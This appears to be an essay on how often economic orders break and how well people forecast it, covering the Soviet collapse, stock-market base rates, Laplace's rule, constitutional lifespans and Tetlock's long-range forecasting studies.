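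That exception is almost certainly Andrei Amalrik, who wrote *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?* in 1969. Time's *An Apocalyptic View of Russia's Future* summarised his answer as no, because of upheaval at home and war with China. Reeve's *New Notes from Underground* reports that Amalrik expected full-scale guerrilla war with China by 1980 and the end of the empire by 1985. He thought that with the army tied down in the Far East, Germany would reunite, eastern Europe would break away, and nationalists would split the Soviet republics apart.

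Germany did reunite and the empire did break up along national lines, but without a war with China and about six years later than Amalrik predicted. Under the rule that a forecaster must get the time right, his prophecy is a false alarm. It was still much better than the common view, which included no break-up. Reeve compared Amalrik to a tsarist minister, probably Durnovo, who foresaw in 1914 that war would end in violent overthrow.

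Emmanuel Todd, a French demographer in his twenties, did better on timing. In *La Chute finale* (1976), he predicted that the Soviet system would dissolve or collapse within ten, twenty or thirty years. His best-known evidence was infant mortality. Soviet figures showed it rising in the early 1970s, which almost never happens in an industrial country at peace, and then the authorities stopped publishing them. Later demographers argued that part of the rise came from better recording of deaths in Central Asia. Todd may therefore have been partly lucky in his evidence, but he drew a sensible conclusion from the government's decision to withhold the figures.

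Randall Collins, who would later forecast a crisis of mass unemployment, based his forecast of Soviet decline on military geography. The Soviet Union had enemies on several sides and fewer resources than those enemies combined, so holding its empire would cost more than it could afford. Sanderson (1995), in an email headed *re: collapse*, confirms that Collins wrote the essay containing this forecast around 1980 and published it in 1986, but adds that its success may have been luck. *Understanding the End of the Cold War*, from International Affairs at LSE, names Collins among the few scholars who came close. However, Collins expected the decline to take decades, and his theory of empires gave no particular reason why Russians should end up with private banks and shops.

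These correct forecasts also came from a large pool of attempts. Exiles and foreign diplomats had been predicting since 1917 that the Bolsheviks would fall within weeks or months, and few people remember who those forecasters were.

By the end, some insiders could see the collapse coming. On 9 November 1989, the day the Berlin Wall opened, the Soviet Politburo was busy with its own rebellious republics and did not discuss Germany, according to The New York Review of Books. The prime minister, Nikolai Ryzhkov, told his colleagues that he smelled an "overall collapse". Chirot soon wrote in *What Happened in Eastern Europe in 1989?* that the Soviet Union's own territory was at risk, though this was much easier to forecast once the neighbouring governments had fallen.

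### Samuelson's moving date

*Soviet Growth & American Textbooks* (Marginal Revolution, 2010) recounts that Paul Samuelson's 1961 textbook put Soviet output at about half of America's and projected that it would pull ahead between 1984 and 1997. Starting from half the size, the Soviet economy would have caught up in about 23 years if it grew three percentage points a year faster than America's, and in about 35 years if it grew two points faster. By 1980 Samuelson had moved the dates to 2002 and 2012 without discussing why.

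The textbook numbers contradicted one another. Levy and Peart (2011), in *Soviet growth and American textbooks*, found that the books kept reporting faster Soviet growth while leaving the ratio of Soviet to American output unchanged. If Soviet output had grown two or three percentage points a year faster than American output since 1961, it should have reached between 70 and 90 percent of the American level by 1980. Campbell McConnell's rival textbook still put the Soviet economy at half the size of the American one in 1990.

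Levy and Peart blame the textbooks' model more than their authors' politics. Samuelson and McConnell assumed that every economy uses its resources efficiently, so a country that invests more must grow faster. Lorie Tarshis and Robert Heilbroner, who were further to the left, described how Soviet institutions actually worked and avoided the mistake. In Bet On It's *Why Were American Econ Textbooks So Pro-Soviet?*, the economist Bryan Caplan suspects that a wider sample that included right-wing economists would show that ideology mattered more. He also quotes the claim in Samuelson's 1989 edition that a command economy can "function and even thrive".

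Brad DeLong has defended the projections as a reasonable use of standard growth theory. He argues that planned economies are inefficient, but that heavy investment can still let them catch up for a while if the inefficiency doesn't get worse. Caplan disputes this defence in Bet On It's *The Solow Model and Soviet Growth Optimism*. DeLong's argument justifies the 1961 edition fairly well, but not repeating the projection for two decades while the gap failed to close.

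### Why revolutions surprise people

Timur Kuran, an economist, thinks that surprises like 1989 are unavoidable, because people who hate a government tend to hide it until enough others speak up. In Kuran's 1989 model, a person openly joins the opposition once

F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x).

*S* is the share of society, weighted by influence, that already backs the opposition in public. *F* is the social reward for siding with the opposition and *f* is the reward for siding with the government, and each grows with that side's numbers. The person's private preference, *x*, runs from 0 for a convinced loyalist to 1 for a convinced opponent, and *N* is the satisfaction of expressing that preference honestly. As *S* rises, the left side grows and the right side shrinks, so people with progressively milder objections to the government find it worth switching to the opposition.

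In a hypothetical group of ten people, one will protest alone, two will each join if they see two others protesting, and the rest need to see three, four, five, six, seven, eight and nine. One person protests and nobody joins. But if one of the two who needed to see two others has a bad week and now needs to see only one, that person joins, which brings in a third, then a fourth, until all ten are protesting. A secret policeman watching the day before would have seen one protester in either case.

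Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) applies the idea to eastern Europe. It cites a survey from February and March 1990 in which the Allensbach Institute, a German polling organisation, asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected such a peaceful revolution. Five percent said yes, 18 percent said yes but not so fast, and 76 percent said it had completely surprised them. The true share of people who were completely surprised was probably higher, because people tend to remember having expected whatever happened.

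Poland's election of June 1989 is a good test of the theory, because a secret ballot lets people show their private preferences safely. Solidarity, the opposition movement, won every seat it was allowed to contest in the lower house and 99 of 100 in the senate, which shocked both sides. Communist governments ran opinion polls but kept them secret. Kuran cites a Czechoslovak polling bulletin with instructions to researchers not to show it even to their friends.

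Other evidence fits this explanation less well. The sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp points out that surveys from 1990 suggest East German protesters had overestimated their chance of changing the regime. If so, some protested partly because they were too hopeful, not just because they had judged the size of the crowd correctly. But Curry, in *Before the Fall*, reports that East German activists had not imagined bringing down the Communist Party, and that many wanted a better socialism rather than West German capitalism. Even someone who had foreseen the crowds could have been wrong about the economic outcome.

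Kuran also predicted that revolutions would continue to surprise everyone. The prediction wasn't very risky, but it has held. *Explaining the Unexpected* (Walters and Howard, 2014) found that the Arab uprisings of 2011 surprised political scientists just as the revolutions of 1989 had.

Kuran's *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* (1995) appeared in the same journal issue as an article by Collins on having predicted the Soviet collapse. The two positions are more compatible than they look, because Collins could see from maps and budgets that the empire was weak, but neither Collins nor Kuran could have named the year it would collapse.

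### How China left the plan

On 4 June 1989, the day of the Polish election, Chinese troops were clearing protesters out of central Beijing. The Chinese Communist Party stayed in power but still replaced most of the country's planned economy over about 25 years.

The change began in the countryside after 1978, when local officials let families farm their own plots, deliver a quota to the state and sell the rest. By 1984 nearly all farm families worked this way. Factories got a similar deal. A steel mill might owe the state 100 tons at the official price and be free to sell anything extra at the market price. As output grew, the planned 100 tons became a smaller share of it, so nobody had to abolish the plan all at once. Thomas Piketty, Li Yang and Gabriel Zucman estimated in 2019 that the public share of China's wealth fell from about 70 percent in 1978 to about 30 percent in 2015. The state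 still owns all urban land and the largest banks, but most people now work for private employers or themselves, so the grade is transformation.

The reformers did not foresee much of this. Deng Xiaoping, who led them, said in 1987 that nobody had anticipated their greatest success, the boom in small rural factories. Mao, who opposed such changes, arguably came closer. In 1963 he warned that if officials neglected class struggle, the old order would return within a few decades at most, and he later purged Deng for taking "the capitalist road".

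Scholars still disagree about why China transformed and the Soviet Union broke down. Some economists stress that most Chinese were farmers who gained immediately from selling their own crops, while most Soviet workers depended on state firms that reform threatened. Others stress that the Chinese party was willing to shoot protesters. Both factors probably contributed.

### What part did technology play?

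Technology affected these orders mostly through war, and no machine ended any of them directly. Durnovo had warned that Russia had too few heavy guns, machine guns and military railways, and that it relied on foreign industry for supplies.

Technology is a more plausible cause in the Soviet case. Planners could copy steelworks and tractor plants but fell further behind in computers, and by the 1980s Soviet generals were openly worried. However, Cuba and North Korea fell at least as far behind and kept their planned economies after 1991. Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller found in 2009 that Western television, which most East Germans could watch every evening, had if anything made them more content with the regime, apparently because it was entertaining. Their finding weakens another popular explanation, that Western television helped bring the regime down.

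### One plague, two outcomes

The Black Death shows how little a forecaster can infer from a shock about the order that will follow. Between 1347 and 1351 it killed perhaps a third to a half of Europeans. Survivors had more land each, and lords had fewer people to work for them. In England, Parliament tried to hold wages at their old level, but a century later labourers' real wages had roughly doubled, and by 1500 serfdom had almost disappeared.

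East of the Elbe, lords increased their control over peasants instead. A Polish law of 1496 let only one peasant a year leave each village, and another in 1520 required at least one day of unpaid work a week. Russia bound its peasants to the land permanently in 1649.

The economist Evsey Domar explained in 1970 that when labour is scarce and land is plentiful, peasants can work for themselves, so landowners who don't farm must either pay them well or take away their freedom to leave. West Indian planters with empty land nearby faced the same choice after slavery ended. Economics alone doesn't determine which option landowners choose. The historian Robert Brenner argued that western European villages were better organised to resist their lords than eastern ones. Other historians point to stronger towns in the west, where runaways could find work, or to the profits that eastern lords made by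 exporting grain.

The comparison is loose because the eastern laws came one to three centuries after the plague, and pollen from old lake beds suggests that parts of Poland lost few people to it. The Black Death may have been only a small cause of what happened in the east. Even in the places it hit hardest, a forecaster in 1350 who knew the exact death toll could not have predicted the outcome without also knowing how strong the lords were.

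### Farming and factories

The strongest case for technology as a cause of breakdown comes from much longer periods. People began growing crops in the Near East more than 11,000 years ago, and farming took more than 4,000 years to reach Britain. Most foragers had shared large game and owned little they couldn't carry. Farmers had fields, herds and grain stores to own, inherit and fight over, and rulers could eventually tax them. Nearly every later economic order depended on this change.

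Even here, technology may not have come first. Samuel Bowles and Jung-Kyoo Choi argued in 2013 that early farming yielded no more food per hour of work than foraging. Farming made sense only where neighbours already respected a family's claim to its crop, so farming and private property probably developed together.

Industrialisation changed economies faster, over generations rather than millennia. About three-quarters of American workers farmed in 1800, and fewer than 2 percent do now. Most free families worked for themselves in 1800, while most of their descendants work for an employer. This changed one of the basic rules. Britain is a weaker example, because many English families already lived on wages before steam-powered mills existed.

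Industrial powers could also break an order from outside. The United States used steamships to force its way into Japanese waters in 1853. Reformers who feared conquest seized power in 1868, and within a decade they had abolished the feudal domains, given farmers title to their land and ended the hereditary pay of the samurai warrior class. Modern weapons contributed greatly to this rupture. But Britain had defeated China with the help of steamships by 1842, and China's imperial order lasted another seventy years.

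Most of the people best placed to foresee industrialisation did not. Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, the year James Watt's first commercial steam engines began operating, and expected every country to reach a limit to its wealth and stop growing. Marx and Engels described how industry was overturning the old way of life in 1848, when factories in Lancashire had already been spinning cotton for more than seventy years.

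## How often do economic orders break?

To calculate a base rate, we have to count the economies that could have broken and didn't, as well as the ruptures in Russia, China and eastern Europe. Stock markets make this easier because when a new government takes every firm without paying, shares become worthless and the exchange shuts, and the dates of both events are recorded.

### Two total losses in 23 markets

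*Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026* (Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, 2026) has the longest consistent record, covering 35 markets over up to 126 years. Only 23 of these markets have data going back to 1900 (Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, 2024, *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2024*). Shareholders lost everything in two of the 23, Russia in 1917 and China in 1949, and neither market reopened until the early 1990s. The other 21 also closed at times, mostly during wars, but investors still owned something when trading resumed.

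Investment Officer, a news site for fund managers, counts another Russian wipeout in 2022. After the invasion of Ukraine, sanctions and Russian countermeasures stopped foreigners from selling their Russian shares, and index companies priced those shares at practically zero. But Russians resumed trading when the Moscow exchange reopened after about four weeks, and most private owners kept their firms. Russia's economic order didn't change, so the count of ruptures stays at two.

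Two ruptures in 23 markets over 126 years, or 2,898 market-years, is a risk of about 0.07 percent per market per year.

### From one year to twenty-five

If the risk of rupture in one year is *p*, the chance of getting through that year is 1 − *p*. The chance of getting through *T* years in a row is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *T* times, so the chance of at least one rupture is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*.

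With *p* = 0.00069 and *T* = 25, the chance of survival is 0.99931^25, or about 0.983, which leaves a 1.7 percent chance of rupture. Multiplying *p* by 25 gives almost the same answer because the risk is so small, but it overstates larger risks. A risk of 4 percent a year compounds to 64 percent over 25 years, not 100 percent.

The roughly 117 years when Russia's and China's markets were closed could arguably be excluded, since those countries had no private shareholders to lose anything. Excluding them raises the 25-year risk only to 1.8 percent. The small number of ruptures creates much more uncertainty. With two events in 2,898 market-years, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 25-year risk runs from 0.2 to 6 percent.

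### Adding eastern Europe

The 23 markets include none of the countries where communists took power under Soviet occupation. Warsaw, Prague and Budapest had stock exchanges in 1900, and Romania, Bulgaria and Yugoslavia had them between the wars. Shareholders in all six markets lost their firms in the late 1940s. The table adds these markets, counting each from 1900 for simplicity and leaving out the years when it was closed.

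| Markets counted | Ruptures | Market-years | Risk per year (percent) | Risk over 25 years (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 markets, all years | 2 | 2,898 | 0.07 | 1.7 |
| 23 markets, open years only | 2 | 2,780 | 0.07 | 1.8 |
| Plus Poland, Czechoslovakia, Hungary | 5 | 3,030 | 0.17 | 4 |
| Plus Romania, Bulgaria, Yugoslavia | 8 | 3,260 | 0.25 | 6 |
| Plus eight old exchanges elsewhere | 8 | 4,260 | 0.19 | 4.6 |

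Adding the six extra markets more than triples the estimated risk. But we added them because they broke, which makes the rate too high. The last row partly corrects for this by including eight exchanges in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Greece, Hong Kong, India, Mexico and Singapore. Dimson and colleagues describe these exchanges as more than a century old, though their own data for them start only after 1950. Some of these countries had coups, defaults and large nationalisations, but none abolished private ownership of industry. Including them lowers the 25-year risk to between 4 and 5 percent.

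A sample that others collected for another purpose provides a check. *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century* (Jorion and Goetzmann, 1999) gathered share prices for 39 markets from the 1920s to 1996, including many that war or expropriation had interrupted. *Financial Markets in the Face of the Apocalypse* (Białkowski and Ronn, 2014) reworked that study with 38 countries and listed 13 that lost basic civil and property rights at some point between 1933 and 1952. In nine of the 13, including France, Norway and Japan, private owners held most of industry when normal trading resumed. Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia had no stock market again until the 1990s. Egypt is hard to classify because army officers took power in 1952 but nationalised most large firms only around 1961.

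The 38 countries provide roughly 2,400 market-years. Three ruptures in that time imply a risk of about 3 percent over 25 years, and counting Egypt raises it to 4 percent. These figures are probably a little low because Russia is missing, its market having closed before the sample begins.

Białkowski and Ronn would count all 13, which would triple the 25-year risk to about 13 percent. They argue that shares are worth nothing to an owner without civil rights, and that a government able to rob some owners can rob any of them. The argument is strongest for Germany, where the Nazis took Jewish owners' firms, homes and citizenship within a few years. For those owners, the basic rules had certainly ended. But most other German shareholders kept their property, as did most shareholders in occupied Denmark and Norway. I would not call these cases ruptures of the whole economic order, but a reader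 could reasonably disagree.

### Markets that start after the disaster

Survivorship bias can remove ruptures from the data. The *Credit Suisse Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2018* (Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, 2018) reports that its database gained Russia and China only in 2013, Austria at about the same time and Portugal a year later. A researcher using the best available data in 2012 could have found 19 markets with no total losses in over a century and concluded that private ownership almost never breaks down.

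Adding more countries doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Dimson, Marsh and Staunton now follow 90 markets, but their data for Poland and Hungary begin in 1993. Counting every market from its first year in the database would add many years without a breakdown for these two countries and miss the earlier breakdown in each. The problem is common. Goetzmann and Jorion point out in *Re-emerging Markets* that most of today's "emerging" markets had existed before and failed.

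Judging capitalism by American history can mislead people in the same way. Jorion and Goetzmann found that American share prices rose by 4.3 percent a year after inflation between 1921 and 1996, the fastest of any country, while the median for the others was 0.8 percent.

Stock-market samples also miss some ruptures. Cuba's government took over nearly all large industry in 1960, and Vietnam's did the same in the south after 1975, but the samples above include neither case. They also omit the end of slavery in the West Indies and the American South, because most of slaveholders' property was not in shares. Much of Africa and Asia had no stock exchange in 1900. The rates in the table therefore describe countries with well-developed private industry, and would be a poor guide to a colony or a country of small farms.

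Share prices gave investors some warning that a market was about to disappear, but not much. NBER's *A Century of Global Stock Markets* (1997), a summary of Jorion and Goetzmann's early results, reports that markets that disappeared had fallen by 27 percent in the year before, against 16 percent for markets that closed but later recovered. Ordinary slumps are often worse. Białkowski and Ronn found that Polish and French shares each lost about 23 percent between February 1938 and their last trades before defeat. Swedish shares lost 36 percent at their lowest point and British shares 55 percent, though neither country was conquered. The comparison is slightly unfair, because trading in Warsaw and Paris stopped before investors could react to the worst news. Even so, anyone judging the danger by share prices would have worried more about Britain and Sweden than about Poland and France.

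### Ruptures come in clusters

All eight ruptures in the table happened between 1917 and 1949, but the compounding formula assumes that the risk is the same every year. From 1914 to 1949, the 37 markets in the table's last row had eight ruptures in about 1,290 market-years, or 0.6 percent a year, which compounds to 14 percent over 25 years. In the remaining 90 years, they had none in almost 3,000 market-years.

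An average of these two periods describes neither of them. It may be better to estimate how likely another period like 1914–49 is, and then what share of orders would break if it came. Suppose the chance of such a period in the next 25 years is one in five. If 14 percent of orders would break in it, the risk for a typical country is about 3 percent. This is close to the earlier estimates, but it depends on a forecast about great wars, which people can argue about directly. Someone who thinks another world war is very unlikely would estimate a much lower risk.

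The formula also can't predict how many countries will break together. If six named countries each had an independent 1.7 percent chance of rupture over 25 years, the chance of all six breaking would be about one in 40 billion. But six eastern European countries did break within a few years of each other, because the same army had entered most of them. Financial shocks can spread just as fast. Global Financial Data's *The Nazis and the Stock Markets* reports that nearly every stock market in the world had closed by 1 August 1914, each to avoid heavy selling from the others.

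The eight ruptures therefore provide much less information than eight independent cases would, because they followed from about three events: Russia's defeat and revolution, the Soviet advance into eastern Europe, and the Chinese civil war. These three are also connected, since both world wars helped cause them.

Three such events in 126 years is a rate of 2.4 percent a year, which implies a 45 percent chance that at least one market economy somewhere in the world will break over 25 years. Counting Cuba and Vietnam would raise that chance. A forecast that a particular country will break in the next generation is probably wrong, even though the historical record supports expecting a break somewhere.

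Planned economies have broken down much more often. The Soviet order lasted about 70 years, and seven others in eastern Europe (Albania, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary, Poland and Romania) lasted about 42 years each. That makes eight ruptures in roughly 364 combined years, or a 43 percent chance of rupture over 25 years. Including Cuba and North Korea, which have kept their orders, lowers the figure to about a third. However, most of these ruptures followed from a single decision in Moscow to stop using force, so the rate would have looked like zero as late as 1988.

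### The world economy as a single case

These rates are all for single countries. The world market economy as a whole has never broken, if we date it from the 1820s. We can't estimate its risk by dividing ruptures by years, because the result would be zero, and 200 years without a rupture don't prove that the next year is safe.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out the rule of succession for this situation in the eighteenth century. If something has not happened in *n* trials, the chance that it happens in the next one is 1/(*n* + 2). Two hundred years contain eight periods of 25 years, so the chance of a break in the next period is 1/(8 + 2), or 10 percent.

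The same reasoning works year by year. Suppose that at the start, every possible yearly risk *p* between 0 and 1 seems equally likely. A world with risk *p* survives *n* years with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the average of that over all values of *p* is 1/(*n* + 1). The average chance of surviving *m* further years as well is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that a world that has already survived *n* years will survive *m* more:

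(*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1).

For *n* = 200 and *m* = 25 this is 201/226, or 89 percent, so the chance of a break is 11 percent.

Laplace's rule depends on strong assumptions. It treats the yearly risk as unknown but constant, so 1850 and 2026 count as equally dangerous. It also ignores everything except the number of safe years. And it starts by treating all risks as equally likely, which is strange because it implies a 50 percent chance of collapse in the first year. A common alternative, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, starts with more weight on very low and very high risks and gives about 6 percent.

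The starting date matters at least as much. If the world market economy began only in the 1920s, the year-by-year rule gives a 20 percent chance of a break in the next 25 years. If it began in the 1520s, when European merchants were already trading across oceans, the chance is about 5 percent. Both figures assume that it has not broken so far, which could be disputed because about a third of the world's people lived under communist governments by 1980. I would count that as the market economy shrinking, since world trade and private ownership continued elsewhere.

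Survivorship bias is a smaller worry here than for a forecast of human extinction. If the world market economy had ended in 1932, people would still have been around to record it.

The 10 percent figure is also higher than the 4 or 5 percent for a typical country, even though a world break should be rarer than a break in one country, since it would require many countries to break at about the same time. The world figure is higher because Laplace's rule uses only eight observations and leaves out thousands of market-years from individual countries. I think a forecaster who also uses the country evidence should estimate well below 10 percent, unless they can identify a cause that would hit most large economies at once. Whether AI could be such a cause is a separate question.

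### Why constitutions die younger

Political institutions break far more often than systems of property. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009), a study of constitutions since 1789, found that half of all national constitutions last no more than nineteen years.

Other sources give different figures. The publisher's description of the book gives a halfway point of nine years, and *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2006), an early draft of the research, gives a median of eight years and a mean of 14.9. The difference probably comes partly from how constitutions still in force are counted. If one adopted in 2000 was still in force in 2006, recording its lifespan as six years makes constitutions look more fragile than they are.

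The yearly death rates also count against nine. In a passage from the book that I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009) reprints, the risk of death peaks at about 27 in 1,000 when a constitution is fifteen years old, then falls to about 20 in 1,000 by age fifty. Even if the risk were at its peak every year, 78 percent of constitutions would live past nine. (About 59 percent would live past nineteen, so these rates don't fit the book's median perfectly either, but they are much closer.)

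A median life of nineteen years implies a risk of about 3.6 percent a year, or 60 percent over 25 years. That is more than ten times the risk for private ownership in the stock-market samples. The lifespans of constitutions also differ widely between regions. In the 2006 draft, Elkins and colleagues report averages of 32 years in western Europe and 12.4 in Latin America. The Dominican Republic and Haiti have each written a new constitution about every three years.

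One reason for the gap is that a constitution is much easier to replace than an economic order. A general can suspend a constitution in an evening, as the Thai army did in September 2006 to one that was nine years old and widely admired. Thailand's farms, shops and factories still had the same owners the next morning. A government that wants to end private ownership has to take over thousands of firms, find people to run them, and deal with everyone who loses property.

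Rulers also have more to gain from a new constitution, which can give a president another term or a weaker parliament. The 2007 version of the paper treats ambitious leaders as a principal threat to constitutions. But a president who confiscates private industry risks losing the taxes and investment that pay for the army and the police. This is probably why most coup leaders leave property alone. Białkowski and Ronn studied military coups in Latin America and elsewhere and judged that none except Egypt's had ended the country's capital market.

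The two kinds of institution can also change separately. Americans abolished slavery, one of the basic rules of the South's economy, by amending a constitution that is still in force. The Soviet Union replaced its constitution in 1977 but kept central planning.

Some of the gap comes from the definitions. Elkins and colleagues count a constitution as dead when a government suspends it or formally replaces it, even if the new text is much like the old one. An economic order counts as broken only when it loses a basic rule. If we judged property systems by the same standard as constitutions, Britain's nationalisations after 1945 and its privatisations in the 1980s might each count as the end of a system.

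## How accurate are long-range forecasts of political and economic change?

A base rate gives every country in a group the same risk. Forecasters can improve on it only if they can tell, years ahead, which countries are at higher risk. Researchers have seldom tested whether anyone can do this, because a test requires precise forecasts and decades of waiting. There seems to be no such test for the end of economic orders. The closest study tested forecasts about nuclear weapons and national borders.

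### Nuclear weapons and borders

The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and another 34 in 1997 to forecast slow changes in world politics over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, scored the answers after the last questions came due in 2022. Both groups estimated the probability that each of 21 candidates, such as Pakistan, Iran and Sweden, would declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test explosion. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about borders, such as whether part of Canada would secede or whether the border between Russia and Ukraine would move.

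The main measure was the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose someone gave Pakistan a 70 percent chance of testing a nuclear bomb. It did in 1998, so the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it hadn't, the score would have been (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. A person who answers 50 percent to everything always gets 0.25.

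That score is easy to beat when changes are rare. Nuclear status changed in 5 of the 42 questions with a 25-year horizon, or 12 percent. (The five changes involved only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, because two of them were on both lists.) Someone who gave every country a zero chance of change would have had 37 perfect scores and five of the worst possible, for an average of 0.12, despite missing every change. Tetlock and colleagues therefore compared the forecasters with two simple rules, always predicting no change and always predicting the true base rate, which nobody could have known in advance.

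| Question | How often change occurred (percent) | Always "no change" | Always the base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 12 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
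| Borders, 25 years | 23 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Over all three periods, experts on nuclear proliferation averaged 0.034 and non-experts 0.057. For the countries that went nuclear within 25 years, experts had put the chance at 72 percent on average, and non-experts at 52 percent. When experts put a country's chance above 50 percent, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for non-experts.

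Experts were no better than non-experts at forecasting border changes. Their average score was 0.097, compared with 0.092 for non-experts, a difference small enough to be chance. Both groups beat the base rate, so they had some foresight, but on average they gave the borders that moved within 25 years only about a 40 percent chance of moving.

The spread of nuclear weapons is probably easier to forecast than border changes because a bomb takes years to build and specialists know what to look for. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the answers to a few questions might predict most of the experts' forecasts, such as whether a country has a weapons programme, whether it feels threatened, and whether allies or sanctions could dissuade it. No comparable checklist exists for secessions and border wars. Changes of economic order are probably more like border changes, since the ruptures in China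 and eastern Europe depended mainly on who won a war.

On the 25-year questions, the forecasters overestimated nuclear proliferation by about 6 percentage points on average and underestimated border change by about 3. (The paper's text and table are inconsistent on whether the second error is statistically significant.) So the study doesn't support a general rule that people overestimate or underestimate change.

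Most forecasters also raised their estimates too little as the period got longer. A steady risk of 10 percent over five years compounds to 41 percent over 25 years, but people who started at 10 percent or more usually gave longer-range estimates below the compounded figure. Averaging many people's forecasts helped, especially at 25 years.

### An easy test in a calm period

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the study's weaknesses. They chose slow changes so that forecasters would have some chance of being right. Only four of the 1988 forecasters counted as nuclear experts, and forecasters classified themselves by answering a question about their careers. They had about a minute for each country. They also had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points, so someone who thought the risk was 3 percent had to write either 0 or 10, and 65 percent of all answers were zero. Forecasters therefore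 could not record the 4 or 5 percent risk that the stock-market record suggests for a typical market economy over 25 years.

The results also rest on very few events. Three countries acquired nuclear weapons, and nine border questions ended in a change. Several of those changes followed from the break-up of Yugoslavia or from Russia's disputes with its neighbours, just as several economic ruptures followed from the Soviet army's advance.

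The 1997 group's forecasts of nuclear war show how much one event can change accuracy scores. Nuclear experts gave a 5 percent chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and non-experts gave 13 percent. Nobody used one, so the experts scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if someone had used one by 2007, the experts would have scored 0.85 and the non-experts 0.73, where lower scores are better. People who expect calm will look accurate in any calm period, whether or not they judged the danger correctly. The same is true of everyone who has predicted since 1949 that Western market economies would survive.

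### The experts Tetlock tested first

The long-range questions were a sideline to a much larger project. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock reported on forecasts by 284 experts about elections, growth, government spending, wars and much else, mostly one to five years ahead. Specialists struggled to beat experts from other fields, and both struggled to beat a simple extrapolation of base rates. Journalists often summarised this as experts doing no better than dart-throwing chimpanzees, which Tetlock and colleagues call an exaggeration.

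In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser reports that on forecasts of one or two years, experts' probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points. Their forecasts accounted for about 16 percent of the variation in outcomes. On longer forecasts, mostly three to five years, the gap was about 16 points and the forecasts accounted for about 13 percent of the variation. Accuracy fell less with time than people tend to assume, but it was already low on the shorter forecasts.

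The book's most useful finding for judging forecasts of collapse is that experts who explained most things with one big idea did worse than experts who drew on many, and did worst on long-range forecasts in their own field. Marx, Rosa Luxemburg and the Technocrats' leader Howard Scott all seem to belong in the first group. This explanation of their failures is better supported than Boldizzoni's "desire or fear", because Tetlock scored both kinds of thinker on the same sort of questions and Boldizzoni had no comparison group.

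### Grading old predictions

Muehlhauser tried scoring long-range forecasts from the thousands already in print, rather than waiting another 25 years for results, but learned little. Many of the forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964 was that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of "reliable". Others were precise, but the data needed to check them had gone missing or came from sources that disagreed.

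Hardly any forecasters gave probabilities. Words such as "likely" are a poor substitute because readers can misjudge the odds the writer had in mind. In 1961, American military chiefs gave the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba a "fair chance" of success, which may have misled President Kennedy. The man who wrote the phrase later said he had meant odds of three to one against.

Graders can mark a precise forecast wrong even when most people would call it close. In 1978 someone predicted that 55.2 percent of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be in work in 1990, and the actual figure was 58.5 percent. Researchers hired by Open Philanthropy to grade such forecasts treated this one as a prediction of *when* the rate would reach 55 percent. That had happened in 1985, so they marked the forecast wrong.

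Muehlhauser also found that most old forecasting exercises lacked a baseline. An 80 percent success rate is hard to interpret without one, because the forecaster may be very skilled or may have made easy predictions, such as that the population would keep growing.

The measured accuracy of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions depends heavily on who grades them. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with him, put Kurzweil's accuracy at 86 percent by counting predictions that came true a year or two late. On a strict reading of the list Diamandis cited, only 4 of the 59 predictions clear enough to grade were correct, or 7 percent. For example, Kurzweil predicted that telephones would translate conversations between languages by the early 2000s. Translation software existed by then but worked far too poorly for phone calls, so a lenient grader could count the prediction as nearly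 right while a strict one would count it as wrong.

Other well-known futurists do about as badly by the strict standard. The physicist Michio Kaku gets about 3 percent for the first part of *Visions* (1997), and the business writer Patrick Dixon gets 10 percent for *Futurewise* (1998). Microsoft's executives, who knew far more about the technology than the futurists did, described the coming internet much better in their internal memos of the 1990s. This comparison isn't a fair test of whether deep knowledge improves forecasts, since people still read those memos largely because they turned out to be right.

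### Turchin's turbulent decade

In 2010 Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, predicted in the journal *Nature* that the next decade would bring growing instability to the United States and western Europe. The model behind the forecast multiplies three measures: how badly ordinary people are doing, how many ambitious people are competing for too few elite positions, and how weak the state is. If each doubles, the total pressure rises eightfold. Turchin also relied on a longer pattern. TIME reports that he studied American unrest from 1780 to 2010 and found turmoil about every 50 years from 1870 to 1970, which made 2020 the next date.

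*The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade* (Turchin and Korotayev, 2020) checked the forecast against an international archive that counts protests and riots. It found that anti-government demonstrations and riots had risen sharply in the United States, Britain and the other western European countries it studied. Turchin (2020) writes that he and Korotayev started this work in January 2020, so neither the pandemic nor the huge protests that summer after the police killing of George Floyd prompted it.

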